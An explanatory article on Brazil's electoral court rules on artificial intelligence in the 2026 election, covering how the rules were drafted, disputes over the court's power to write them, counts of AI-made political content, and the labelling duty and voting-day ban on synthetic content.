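# Brazil's rules on artificial intelligence in the 2026 election

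## The electoral court and how its AI rules were written

Brazil's rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2026 election are part of a court resolution on election advertising. The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE), which runs the country's elections and judges election disputes, adopted the first of these rules in February 2024 and added to them on 2 March 2026. The rules first applied to a national election seven months later, when Brazilians chose a president, state governors, and federal and state legislators.

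The rules apply to candidates, parties, and the companies behind social networks, messaging apps and chatbots. A campaign must label images and sound that it makes with AI. It may not use a deepfake, a synthetic recording that creates or alters someone's image or voice, to help or hurt a candidate. A chatbot may not recommend a candidate, even if a voter asks it to. Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, reported that AI-made false content rose 308% between 2024 and 2025.

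### A court that runs elections

A branch of the judiciary runs Brazil's elections, work that many countries give to an electoral commission or a ministry. The TSE heads this branch, and each state has a regional electoral court below it. These courts register voters and candidates, operate the electronic voting machines, count the votes, declare the winners and hear election lawsuits.

Seven justices sit on the TSE. Under the constitution, three come from the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), Brazil's supreme court, and two from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for ordinary federal law. The president of the republic appoints the other two from a list of six lawyers that the STF draws up. Justices serve two-year terms, renewable once, and the TSE's president and vice-president are always STF justices. The bench can therefore change between the writing of a rule and its first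 use, as it did in 2026.

The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) gets its power to write rules from statute. The preamble to its *Resolução nº 23.755*, the amendment of 2 March 2026, cites three provisions. Article 23, IX of the Electoral Code of 1965 lets the TSE issue the instructions it considers suitable for carrying out the code. Article 105 of Law 9.504 of 1997, the general law on elections, gives the TSE until 5 March of the election year to issue the instructions needed to execute that law faithfully. The TSE must first hear the parties in public, and it may not restrict rights or create penalties that the law does not contain. Article 57-J of the same law, which Congress added in 2017, is broader where the internet is concerned and directs the TSE to regulate online election advertising according to the technology in use at each election.

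Congress has an earlier deadline than the TSE. Under Article 16 of the constitution, a law that changes the electoral process does not apply to elections held within a year of its entry into force. From early October 2025, Congress could no longer change that process for the 2026 election, while the TSE still had five months. The extra time matters because generative AI changes so quickly.

### Election advertising, and two ways to sue over it

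Election advertising (*propaganda eleitoral*) is communication that seeks votes. Law 9.504 allows it only after 15 August of the election year, so the 2026 campaign opened on 16 August. Before that date, a would-be candidate may give interviews, attend party meetings and take public positions, but may not explicitly ask for votes. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), which introduced the first articles on AI, lets a judge infer such a request from any words that mean the same as "vote for".

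The 2024 resolution also applied the labelling duty and the deepfake ban to political content published outside the campaign period, so a party could not avoid them by releasing a fabricated video in June. But the advertising rules do not cover messages that a person sends privately or within a restricted group, so a voter who forwards the same video to a family chat is not engaged in election advertising.

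Anyone who wants a court to act against irregular advertising normally files a representation (*representação*). This is a fast lawsuit that judges decide mainly on the documents filed at the start. The defendant has two days to answer. The court can order the content removed and impose a fine.

An AIJE (*ação de investigação judicial eleitoral*, an electoral judicial investigation) is a slower proceeding, with much heavier penalties, for abuse of economic or political power or misuse of the media. It allows for witnesses and fuller evidence, and a politician can lose the candidacy or the mandate and the right to stand in later elections. The 2024 resolution allowed both kinds of suit over deepfakes. Under article 9-H, a representation can still lead to a fine after the content has been taken down, and article 9-C, § 2 classes the same conduct as abuse of power, punishable by loss of registration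 or mandate. The same video can therefore lead to a modest fine or to a governor's removal, depending partly on which suit the opponent brings.

### From 2019 to March 2026

The AI rules have always been amendments to Resolution 23.610 of 18 December 2019, the TSE's standing resolution on election advertising, which covers everything from leaflets and loudspeakers to parties' free television airtime. The 2019 version already required campaigns to check the reliability of what they published. It also repeated a much older ban on advertising designed to stir up artificial emotional states in the public.

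Resolution 23.732 of 27 February 2024 added articles 9-B to 9-H in time for that year's municipal elections. Cármen Lúcia was the rapporteur, the justice who prepared the text and proposed it to the others. The new articles covered labels, deepfakes, platforms' duties and a public repository of the TSE's removal decisions. Some additions built on existing rules. For instance, the old ban on artificial emotional states now expressly covered using technology to fabricate audio, images or video that spread falsehoods about candidates.

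In December 2025 Cármen Lúcia, by then the TSE's president, appointed its vice-president, Kassio Nunes Marques, to coordinate the revision of all the standing resolutions for the 2026 election. A working group drew on the court's technical units, its programme against disinformation and its observatory on women's political rights, and included a liaison with the national data protection authority. The regional courts sent suggestions. On 4 February 2026 the TSE held a public hearing on a draft. It gathered further proposals at a hearing for Indigenous peoples, the first of its kind, in the Amazonian city of Belém. The advertising resolution drew 326 contributions, the second-highest total among the resolutions under review.

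The vote came 26 days after the February hearing and three days before the statutory deadline. Cármen Lúcia asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody did. She and Nunes Marques sat with André Mendonça, also of the STF; Antonio Carlos Ferreira and Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the Superior Court of Justice; and the two lawyers, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026), a report for the state news agency Agência Brasil, highlighted the restrictions around voting day and on chatbots. Nunes Marques told the session that every member of the court had contributed to the text, so there was probably no debate because the justices had settled their differences beforehand. In September, however, the court split over the meaning of "deepfake".

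### What the public asked for

The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral published the proposals in a 232-page table, with the proposer's justification and the rapporteur's verdict for each. The consultation website accepted comments only on provisions that the draft touched, so contributors who wanted to write about AI often had to attach their ideas to an unrelated article. One contributor complained that the draft simply kept the 2024 AI rules and concentrated on limiting the removal of social media profiles. If that is right, much of what the 2026 rules later became known for was added after the draft went out for comment.

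For example, a contributor proposed banning both the boosting (paying a platform to show a post to more people) and the first publication of synthetic audiovisual material that simulates a candidate, from 72 hours before the end of the vote until 48 hours after it. The rapporteur marked the proposal "partially accepted". The final ban also starts 72 hours before the end of the vote, but it lasts until 24 hours after and also covers public figures who are not candidates. The resolution does not include other parts of the proposal, such as automatic detection of synthetic content and human review of complaints within four hours.

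Another contributor proposed barring chatbots and virtual assistants from recommending, suggesting or ranking candidates, arguing that such answers threatened voters' freedom of choice and the equality of the contest. The rapporteur partially accepted this proposal too. The court went beyond the proposed wording on one point by expressly applying the ban even when the user requests the recommendation.

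Three refusals are worth knowing about, since each concerns something the final rules leave open:

- A researcher who had studied how electoral courts decide deepfake cases reported marked inconsistencies between them. The remedy on offer was a definition that turned on the capacity to mislead voters and exempted obvious satire and parody.
- A second proposal would have banned agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own through many steps, from running coordinated networks of profiles that simulate public support.
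- A third would have required companies that make image, audio and video generators to mark their output automatically and to keep records of political requests until six months after the winners received their certificates of election.

The table gives no reason for any of these verdicts, and Nunes Marques explained only some of what the court adopted. In the written vote, he said the 72-hour ban was meant to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical stage of the election, and the chatbot rule was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. The public record of the consultation does not explain why satire should have no express exemption or why toolmakers should have fewer duties than platforms. This is a weakness in a procedure whose claim to legitimacy rests partly on public consultation.

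### Whether a court may write such rules

Brazil had no general AI statute for the TSE to apply. The Senate passed Bill 2338 of 2023 in December 2024, but it was still before the Chamber of Deputies when 2026 began. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Tema eleitoral* (2026), a reading list on AI and elections from the court's library, lists Resolution 23.755 as the current norm on AI in election advertising. Its recommended articles include one on the difficulties that the lack of AI regulation causes for the electoral courts.

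Critics of the TSE's role object that the court has filled this gap by legislating. The form of the documents gives some support to the complaint. The 2024 and 2026 amendments both belong to a single case file opened in 2019, which has a case number, a rapporteur and a proclaimed result, but the only interested party is the TSE. The justices who approve a rule there later decide whether someone has broken it. Article 105 permits instructions for executing the law, but they may not create new restrictions on rights or new penalties.

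One participant in the consultation argued that a clause in the draft exceeded the TSE's rule-making power. The clause would have let private individuals pay to boost criticism of public administration before the campaign, an exception that, the participant said, Law 9.504 did not make. The final resolution omits the clause, and the table lists several requests to delete it as accepted. Other contributors had objected that it favoured people with money or upset the balance between incumbents and challengers, so the argument about powers may not have been decisive. The rapporteur rejected a separate proposal to write limits into the resolution itself, including a restrictive reading of any rule that carries a penalty.

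Nunes Marques comes closest to a reply in his vote. He denies that the amendments are a package of measures to threaten and punish election participants, and presents them as a way to let debate flourish. He also describes issuing instructions by 5 March as the TSE's duty under article 105, but his quotation of the article has an ellipsis in place of the verb "may" and the words that forbid the court to restrict rights or invent penalties.

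The TSE could have cited a better authority, the STF's October 2022 decision in ADI 7261. The prosecutor-general had challenged an earlier TSE resolution, on disinformation, arguing that the TSE was usurping the power of Congress, and the STF refused to suspend it. That precedent carries a lot of legal weight, though three of the TSE's seven justices always come from the STF.

The objection is stronger against some rules than others. A duty to label AI-made campaign videos falls well within article 57-J, because Congress asked the TSE to keep the rules on online advertising up to date with technology. The deepfake penalty is harder to defend. Loss of mandate for abuse of power already existed in statute, but judges applying the statute must weigh the gravity of the circumstances, whereas under article 9-C, § 2 of the resolution a breach automatically counts as abuse. The chatbot ban has the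 weakest basis in statute, because a company's answer to a voter's private question is not obviously advertising.

### The election and its result

By August 2026 Nunes Marques had succeeded Cármen Lúcia as president of the TSE, with Mendonça as vice-president and Dias Toffoli as the third justice from the STF. Nunes Marques, the rapporteur of the 2026 rules, therefore presided over the court that enforced them through both rounds of voting. Both he and Mendonça had been appointed to the STF by former president Jair Bolsonaro, whose son was about to run for president.

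Senator Flávio Bolsonaro of the Liberal Party won about 47% of the valid votes in the first round on 4 October, and the incumbent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party, won about 45%, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Because neither won more than half, they went to a run-off on 25 October, which Lula won by 51.79% to 48.21%, a margin of about 4.4 million votes. In his victory speech, Lula called for stronger digital regulation. Any such regulation would be up to Congress, which Xinhua describes as conservative.

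Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the election to be annulled. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that the demand followed chaos at some polling places after a last-minute decision to extend voting by two hours. The STF made that decision amid reports that voters lacked transport. According to Senado Notícias' *Presidente do TSE confirma reeleição de Lula e faz balanço do pleito* (2026), Nunes Marques said that the TSE had never before extended voting hours, but that the alleged transport problems had not significantly affected the count. Abstention fell from 21.08% in the first round to 19.21% in the second.

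Three days after the run-off, Nunes Marques said that the election had proceeded normally and that the court, which had organised it, would examine the challenges to it (Brito, 2026, *Presidente do TSE afirma que eleições transcorreram dentro da normalidade*).

### The AI provisions of 2026

The table lists the provisions on AI and automated accounts that Resolution 23.755 added or amended. It omits the deepfake ban in article 9-C because the ban dates from 2024 and the 2026 amendment did not change its wording.

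| Article of Resolution 23.610 | Rule | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|
| 9-B, opening paragraph | Labels for content made with AI "or equivalent technology" | Campaigns |
| 9-B, § 3-A | No new synthetic content showing candidates or public figures from 72 hours before the end of the vote to 24 hours after | Anyone who publishes or boosts it |
| 9-B, § 4 | Immediate removal of content that breaks the labelling rules or the voting-day ban | Platforms, courts |
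| 9-B, § 5 | A field in which advertisers declare their use of AI | Platforms that sell boosting |
| 9-E, V and VI | Joint liability for leaving up unlawful synthetic content, or copies of content already ordered down | Platforms |
| 9-E, § 2 | A dedicated reporting tool for candidates and parties | Platforms |
| 9-I | Possible reversal of the burden of proof over synthetic content | Judges, defendants |
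| 9-J | Agreements with universities and other bodies for expert analysis | Electoral courts |
| 28, § 1-C, I and II | No ranking, recommending or favouring of candidates, even on request | AI providers |
| 28, § 1-C, III and IV | No sexual or nude imagery of candidates; no advertising that amounts to political violence against women | AI providers |
| 38-A | Removal of fake or automated profiles that repeatedly commit electoral crimes or spread falsehoods about the election | Courts, platforms |
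| 125-B | A compliance plan with measurable indicators | Platforms |

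## How much false content is made with AI

Lupa published its 308% figure on 5 February 2026, the day after the TSE's public hearing on the draft rules. The figure measures growth in the agency's fact-checks about AI-made falsehoods. News reports soon wrongly described it as growth in the falsehoods themselves, which is much harder to measure.

Brazilian researchers have counted AI-made content in samples of what people produced. Even a perfect count would not show how many voters saw that content or whether it changed their votes. The evidence on how many people saw it is rough, and none of the counts from the 2026 campaign measures an effect on votes.

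### The 308% figure

According to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026), 39 of Lupa's fact-checks in 2024 dealt with deepfakes or other AI-generated falsehoods, 4.6% of its total that year. In 2025 there were 159, or 25%. The figures come from the first edition of *Panorama da Desinformação no Brasil*, Observatório Lupa's yearly study of the trends, targets and tactics of disinformation.

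Cases rose from 39 in 2024 to 159 in 2025, an increase of 308%, which makes the 2025 total about 4.1 times the 2024 total. The headline's "more than triples" is true but understates the rise, and "quadruples" would have been right. Whoever wrote it may have read a rise *of* 308% as a rise *to* 308% of the 2024 total.

The two percentages also imply that Lupa did about 850 checks of all kinds in 2024 and about 640 in 2025. Because this total fell by a quarter while AI cases quadrupled, AI's share grew even faster than the number of AI cases.

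| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks on AI-made falsehoods | 39 | 159 | 4.1 |
| Share of all fact-checks | 4.6% | 25% | 5.4 |
| All fact-checks (estimated from the rows above) | about 850 | about 640 | 0.75 |
| AI-made falsehoods with an ideological slant (estimated) | about 13 | about 71 | 5.5 |

The last row is based on the study's finding that almost 45% of the AI-made items in 2025 had an ideological slant, up from 33% in 2024. The typical case in 2024 was a scam, such as a deepfake of a celebrity advertising a fraudulent website. The study concludes that AI became a political weapon in 2025, which fairly describes the trend. But more than half of the 2025 cases had no ideological slant, and their number also rose, from about 26 to about 88.

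More than three-quarters of the AI-made items in 2025 exploited the face or voice of a well-known person. Lula was the target in 36 cases, former president Jair Bolsonaro in 33, and Alexandre de Moraes, the STF justice who led the TSE during the 2022 election, in 30. Those add up to 99, but only about 71 items had an ideological slant, so some items must have shown more than one of the three men or used one of their faces for a non-political purpose, such as a scam.

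The study also found that WhatsApp's part in spreading misinformation fell from almost 90% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while the short-video apps Kwai and TikTok became more important. Lupa's researchers think false content spread to more platforms rather than declining on WhatsApp. The drop could also reflect a change in where Lupa looked. A fact-checker can search public posts on TikTok but sees a private WhatsApp message only if somebody forwards it.

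### What a count of fact-checks measures

Editors choose which fact-checks to publish, and each check counts once, whether the content had ten million views or a few hundred. Lupa averaged fewer than two checks a day in 2025, so its staff can examine only a small part of what circulates, and checking an AI-made video leaves less time for other claims. If editors became more interested in AI during 2025, the AI share of fact-checks would have risen even if the flow of fakes had stayed the same.

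Detection can also raise or lower the count. A synthetic video of a famous politician is often easy to refute, because the politician can deny having said the words, and better software makes it easier to prove that AI was involved. But when Lupa and FAAP, a university in São Paulo, studied at least 40 AI-made political videos and images that went viral between February and June 2026, detection tools frequently failed to identify them, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). The total leaves out any fake that both the software and the staff miss.

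An earlier version of Lupa's count helps show how much the results depend on the period chosen. *Enfrentando deepfakes*, a presentation by the agency's executive director, Natália Leal, with figures dated May 2025, lists 34 AI-generated items among 809 checks for 2024 (4.2%) and 35 among 198 for 2025 (17.7%). The 2024 figures cover the full year, while those for 2025 cover only January to April. The 2024 numbers are slightly below those in the February study, which had 39 cases among about 850 checks. Lupa probably recounted or reclassified some items in between, and the gap is too small to matter much.

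According to one of Leal's slides, the proportion of AI-generated items grew tenfold. Its chart shows 4 items in the first four months of 2024 and 35 in the same months of 2025, nearly nine times as many. The shares on the same slide, 4.2% and 17.7%, differ by a factor of about four. The increase in the same archive can therefore be reported as fourfold, fivefold or ninefold, depending on whether one compares counts or shares, and over which months.

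If both documents counted the same way, subtracting the early 2025 figures from the full-year ones leaves about 124 AI cases among roughly 440 checks for May to December, or 28%. The share therefore kept rising during 2025, from under 18% in the first four months. This rise is better evidence of a real trend than the 308% figure because it does not depend on how few cases Lupa recorded in early 2024. The electoral calendar cannot explain it either, since Brazil voted in 2024 and not in 2025.

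But Lupa's priorities were also changing. Leal's slides show scams rising from 6.8% of checks in 2024 to 18.7% in early 2025, and they present a new Lupa repository devoted entirely to online fraud. Scammers were the main users of AI in the 2024 cases, so a decision to check more scams would by itself have raised the AI count. The figures are not enough to separate that effect from a real increase in false content made with AI.

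Three-quarters of Lupa's checks in 2025 did not involve AI. In July 2026 the agency published a study of political falsehood over five election cycles. According to a summary in the newspaper O Popular, only 34% of the politicians' statements that Lupa had checked were entirely true. The study also found that true material was increasingly being distorted through omission, exaggeration, selective cuts and misleading comparison, all of which can be done without an AI video generator.

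### Wider and earlier counts

Lupa's second study of 2026 covered other fact-checkers' work as well as its own. Ferreira (2026), in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*, reports that Lupa collected 1,294 checks on AI-related disinformation, in at least ten languages, from Google's Fact Check Explorer, a free search tool for published fact-checks. Of these, 160 dated from 2023, 578 from 2025 and 205 from 2026, up to March. Ferreira also reports that 81.2% dated from January 2024 onwards, which implies about 270 in 2024. The international number therefore roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of Lupa's own checks quadrupled.

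The study's search evidently missed a large part of the Brazilian material, so the gap may not mean that AI-made falsehoods spread faster in Brazil. The study found 427 checks in English, 198 in Spanish and 111 in Portuguese. The Portuguese total covers all years and all publishers, yet it is smaller than the 159 cases that Lupa reported from its own work in 2025 alone. Perhaps publishers had not indexed the missing material or had described it in words that the search did not cover. The study is useful for showing the direction of change, but much less useful for comparing countries or languages.

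A document from the MPF, Brazil's federal prosecution service, cites a finding by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a research body, that people used generative AI to produce synthetic content in about 80% of the countries that held competitive elections in 2024. Because the figure is a share of countries, a country with a handful of cases can count the same as one with thousands.

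For Brazil's 2024 elections, the observation group Transparência Eleitoral Brasil examined posts directly instead of fact-checks. *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, by Santano, who coordinates the group, describes the work. The group had hoped to cover more platforms, but in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the replacement required prior approval, so the group studied short TikTok videos from 4 September to 28 October.

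The observers searched TikTok for terms such as "deepfakes" combined with "election", followed 975 accounts of candidates, influencers and media channels, and exchanged material with a research project on AI in elections. They then ran suspect videos through TrueMedia, a free detection tool. The final sample was 20 videos, most of them humorous or satirical. The observers judged that none had a wide enough impact to affect a contest, and concluded that the TSE's 2024 rules suited the problem at the time.

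The observers collected only twenty videos in nearly eight weeks, partly because of their method. A search for the word "deepfakes" finds people who discuss or advertise their use of AI, but will usually miss a fake that its maker wants to pass off as real. Santano acknowledges that much of the selection was manual, because no tool could collect AI-made videos automatically, and that local elections may attract fewer fakes than national ones. The observers also began with the hypothesis that AI use would be limited and mostly humorous, and their search could easily have appeared to confirm this even if it was wrong.

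Even so, the result is reasonably consistent with Lupa's for 2024. Two teams using different methods found few political uses of AI that year, which makes it more likely that the growth since then is real.

University laboratories have also seen an increase, though the numbers are small. Recod.ai, an AI laboratory at the State University of Campinas (Unicamp), examines suspect videos for Witness, an international group that helps people use video to defend human rights. It received 20 such videos in all of 2025 and about 10 in the first months of 2026, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026). These figures are weak evidence about Brazilian elections because they count requests for help, some of which concern other countries, such as a video of a supposed explosion in the Israeli port of Haifa.

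### Counts from the 2026 campaign

By mid-2026 several groups were counting AI-made political content, and their totals differed widely. The Observatório IA nas Eleições, a project of the research organisations Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, analysed 413 items from 1 January to 16 August. It classified 250 of them, about 60%, as satire meant to ridicule a politician (Balduino, 2026, *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório*). But Democracia em Xeque, an institute that monitors political debate online, estimated in August that politicians and their supporters were posting more than 400 AI-made items a day (Caniato, 2026, *Políticos e apoiadores postam mais de 400 conteúdos por dia*).

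So one group counted about as many items in a day as the other did in seven and a half months, most likely because they were counting different things. The group with the lower daily count analysed a selected set of cases, whereas the other tried to capture everything synthetic that a large group of political accounts shared, including harmless decoration. The higher figure is therefore closer to a measure of production, and totals in the hundreds, however carefully checked, are samples.

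Lupa's VigIA project made the most detailed count of the official campaign. Its researchers gathered suspect election posts from social networks and messaging apps and ran them through three detection tools in partnership with Recod.ai, and people reviewed the results. In the first results, for 16 to 26 August, 282 of 314 suspect items were AI-made (Crítica, *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos*, 2026). The number of AI-made posts reached 920 by 28 September (Bezerra, *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*, 2026) and 1,423 by the eve of the run-off, with 54% of them unlabelled (The Rio Times, *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts*, 2026).

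| Period | AI-made items that Lupa confirmed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 16–26 August | 282 | 26 |
| 16 August–28 September | 920 | 21 |
| 16 August–24 October | 1,423 | 20 |

The daily average is surprisingly flat for a campaign approaching two rounds of voting. The researchers' limited capacity probably contributed a lot to this. By 28 September they had registered 1,941 suspect items but analysed only 972. If the rest were similar, the true total at that point was about 1,840, twice the published figure.

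Of the 972 items, 920 (95%) turned out to be AI-made. This high rate shows that the team was good at choosing suspects. The share of all election posts that were synthetic is unknown, because nobody counted them all. Portal iG's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026) claims in its title that deepfakes were taking over the networks, which the count cannot support without that total.

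Lupa's February study counted falsehoods, but VigIA counted any election content made or altered with AI, whether or not it was false, including openly labelled campaign material. The most common purpose, in 414 of the 920 items, was to promote a candidate. About a quarter attacked someone, and a similar share was humour or satire. Comparing the 1,423 with the 159 from 2025 therefore doesn't show that false content grew ninefold.

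Lupa classified 554 of the 920 items, or 60%, as deepfakes. The most common kinds showed journalists announcing false news or celebrities endorsing a candidate they had never endorsed. Lupa's category includes still images, but the TSE's ban covers synthetic audio and video, so 554 is not the number of illegal posts.

Official campaign accounts published 24.5% of the AI-made items, around 225, but candidates and parties published only 29 of the 554 deepfakes. Bezerra attributes the other 525 to ordinary users, a group that includes anonymous accounts. Campaigns therefore used AI heavily but mostly avoided deepfakes, at least on accounts in their own names. The ban on deepfakes may have deterred candidates, who can lose their registration, more than anonymous users, whom a court must first identify. Or campaigns may have left the riskier material to unofficial supporters. Lupa's count is consistent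 with both explanations.

Lula appeared most often in every count that named politicians. Before the campaign, he was the target of one in four AI-made items and Flávio Bolsonaro came second, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA* (2026). Lula appeared in 379 of VigIA's 920 items and Flávio Bolsonaro in 190.

The items that showed a candidate were not all attacks, although some reports described the candidates shown as victims. Of the items showing Lula, 34% attacked his candidacy and 39% were humour or satire. Of those showing Flávio Bolsonaro, 40% were favourable and 28% were humorous.

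Lupa's first campaign count included 202 items from Facebook and 62 from Instagram. WhatsApp, which had dominated the agency's checks in 2024, was not among the top platforms. Private chats are hard to monitor, so this is weak evidence that AI-made content was rare on WhatsApp.

### How many people saw it, and whether it changed votes

View counts are the most direct evidence of reach. *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026), by the Mexican fact-checking outlet Verificado, found that the most frequent use of AI in the campaign was to fake endorsements, in deepfakes with millions of views. Some fakes therefore spread widely, but view counts don't show how many voters saw them. One person can watch a video several times, platforms may count a few seconds as a view, and some viewers live abroad or are too young to vote. View counts also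 exclude copies shared in private messages.

Some research surveys people instead of examining posts, and the most relevant for Brazil is Cetic.br's *Information Integrity* (2026). Cetic.br is the research centre of the organisation that manages the country's internet domain names. The online survey, carried out in August and September 2025, covered 5,250 internet users aged 16 and over, according to *Painel TIC*, Cetic.br's presentation of the method. Among other things, Cetic.br asked them whether they thought they had come across deepfakes, and compared the answers by age group and by the devices they used to go online.

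A question like this is least reliable for people who were deceived by a deepfake, because they do not know it was one and will not report it. Other people may mistake an authentic recording for a deepfake and report it. A rise in reports could therefore reflect more deepfakes, more awareness of them or more suspicion of recordings in general.

Cetic.br also asked its respondents to classify claims as true or false. This is a better test because it does not depend on what people believe about their own experience. But the claims were about the environment, health and technology, so the results do not show how well voters recognise fabricated content about a candidate. The fieldwork also took place a year before the campaign.

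Counting or watching videos cannot show whether they affected votes. The OECD entry on the 40 viral items, which is an AI-generated summary, classifies them as an incident in which AI directly led to harm, and treats the spread of the videos as sufficient proof. The 2024 observers made the opposite judgement about their 20 TikTok videos, also without measuring anyone's opinions.

To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare voters who saw a fake with similar voters who did not. This is difficult with ordinary survey data because platforms and friends tend to send people content that suits their existing views. A fan of Flávio Bolsonaro who saw a fake celebrity endorsement of him would probably have voted for him anyway. An experiment could solve this by randomly assigning who sees the fake, but showing fabricated political material to real voters during a campaign raises ethical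 problems.

To overturn Lula's margin of about 4.4 million votes, around 2.2 million people would have had to switch sides. Even a set of videos with millions of views may not have that effect. The most common purpose of the AI-made posts in Lupa's count was to promote a candidate, and the people who see such a post can all be existing supporters. An effect on turnout, or on a close race for state or federal deputy, would require far fewer people and be even harder to detect.

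## Labelling AI-made campaign content and the ban around voting day

For most of the 2026 campaign, a party could publish AI-made pictures, songs and videos if it labelled them and avoided deepfakes. For roughly four days around each round of voting, the TSE banned new AI-made content that featured a candidate or other public figure, even if it was labelled. Both rules are in Article 9-B of Resolution 23.610.

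### What counts as synthetic content

The opening paragraph of article 9-B requires campaigns to label "synthetic multimedia content" in election advertising. The requirement applies if a campaign has used AI or an equivalent technology to create, replace, omit, merge or superimpose images or sounds, or to change their speed. For example, a campaign that uses AI to erase a bystander from a genuine photograph must label the photograph, because it has omitted part of the image.

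AI-made campaign content does not have to be false, or even realistic, to need a label. Nothing in article 9-B makes realism a condition. The campaign booklet from the Federal District's regional electoral court, TRE-DF (2026), describes synthetic content more narrowly than the resolution, as images, audio or video that simulate reality. An AI-drawn cartoon of a candidate riding a dragon does not simulate reality, but it is still an image created by AI. Realism does matter for the separate deepfake ban, according to *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (Coura, 2026), which reports on the TSE's ruling of 1 September.

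The words "or equivalent technology" are new in 2026. Before that, a campaign that slowed down an opponent's speech until the speaker sounded drunk could argue that it had used an ordinary editing program, not AI. The resolution does not explain what makes a technology equivalent. If the term covers only tools that generate new images or sounds, the slowed-down speech may not need a label, although changing speed is on the list. If it covers any editing software, nearly every campaign video needs a label, because nearly all of them have cuts and overlaid text.

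### Who must label, and how

The duty falls on whoever is responsible for the advertising, normally the candidate, party or coalition. Outside the campaign period, the people and organisations that create and distribute political content have this duty under article 3-C, which the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral added in 2024. Platforms share the duty as far as it can apply to them.

A label must show that the content was fabricated or manipulated and which technology was used. "Made with AI" arguably covers both, but voters can't tell from it whether the whole scene was invented or only the colour of the sky was changed. The resolution leaves unclear whether a campaign must also name the product. A product name would help an investigator trace a video but would mean little to most voters.

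The notice must be explicit, prominent and accessible, and its position depends on the format:

| Format | Where the notice goes |
|---|---|
| Audio | At the start |
| Still image | In a watermark, and in the audio description for blind users |
| Video | At the start, in a watermark and in the audio description |
| Print | On every page or face that contains AI-made material |

Article 9-B sets no minimum size, duration or wording for the notice. The audio notice is the easiest to remove, because anyone can trim the first few seconds of a recording before forwarding it. A watermark is harder to remove, but a user can still crop it out. A campaign may therefore have complied fully even if most of the audience hears or sees an unlabelled copy.

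Under the rules, the platform or a court must immediately take down content that breaks the labelling rule, and the breach can also lead to an investigation for abuse of power.

### Edits that need no label

Article 9-B, § 2 exempts three kinds of work from the notice requirement. Campaigns may improve the quality of images or sound. They may also use AI to produce logos, graphic elements of their visual identity and *vinhetas*, the short stings that open or close a broadcast. The third exemption covers customary campaign marketing techniques. The resolution's example is a composite picture in which a candidate and a supporter appear to have posed together.

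This example is surprising because the composite may show a meeting that never happened. A candidate for state deputy can appear beside a presidential candidate and seem to know them personally. The justification is presumably that Brazilian voters have seen such pictures on leaflets for decades and understand them as a sign of alliance.

Because the exemption is based on custom, it widens as more campaigns use AI, and a party could eventually defend almost any familiar AI effect as customary. Judges can avoid this by asking whether campaigns already used the technique before generative AI, but the resolution does not include this test.

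### Hard cases

Removing traffic noise from a speech improves the sound quality, so it needs no label. Using the same software to delete a heckler, or the long pause before the candidate answers an awkward question, does need one, because it changes the account of what happened and "omit" is one of the listed operations. Similarly, sharpening a blurred photograph improves the image, but taking fifteen years off the candidate's face alters its subject. A workable test is whether the edit makes the event easier to see and hear or changes what the audience learns about it.

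An AI-drawn background usually requires a label. For example, a candidate who records in a studio but appears in front of a busy new hospital has replaced one image with another. A plain background in the party's colours is exempt because it is part of the visual identity. Cases in between, such as a generic city skyline, are harder to classify because a campaign might defend the image as the modern version of a painted backdrop.

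A jingle, the campaign song that Brazilian candidates play from cars and post online, needs a notice at the start if its vocals are AI-generated. The exemption for *vinhetas*, which covers a three-second sting, is unlikely to cover a two-minute song. If the voice imitates a real singer, the deepfake ban may also apply. Under article 23-A of the resolution, an author whose work is used in a jingle without permission can ask a judge to stop it, even if the jingle is labelled or is a parody. The author needs to prove only the lack of express authorisation, not damage or fault.

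Sources disagree about whether campaigns must label AI-written text. An explainer in O Popular (2026) includes text among the formats that campaigns must identify. But the labelling duty in article 9-B concerns multimedia content and operations on images or sounds, so a speech or leaflet drafted by a chatbot appears to fall outside it. This narrower reading is also easier to enforce, since no tool can reliably prove that a chatbot wrote a paragraph. If an AI voice reads the same speech aloud, the campaign has created sound and must label it.

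The most important of these cases is the ordinary voter who posts a satirical AI meme, because satire made up a large part of the AI content researchers found in 2026. Article 27, § 1 allows limits on an identifiable voter's online expression only when it offends the honour or image of a candidate or party, or spreads facts known to be untrue, and omitting a label does neither. The labelling duty also applies only to election advertising. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reports that the court read the deepfake ban as having the same limit.

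A voter who posts an AI-made meme as a joke under their own name probably does not need to label it. The case for leaving it unlabelled is weaker if the account is anonymous, or if the meme asks people to vote for someone, since private citizens can also produce election advertising. If a candidate reposts the meme, the campaign becomes responsible for it and should add the label.

### Declaring AI in a boosted post

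Since March 2026, platforms that sell boosting for political content have had to provide a dedicated field where advertisers declare the use of AI. Under Article 9-B, § 5, this declaration is separate from the label, so a campaign that fills in the field must still label the content itself.

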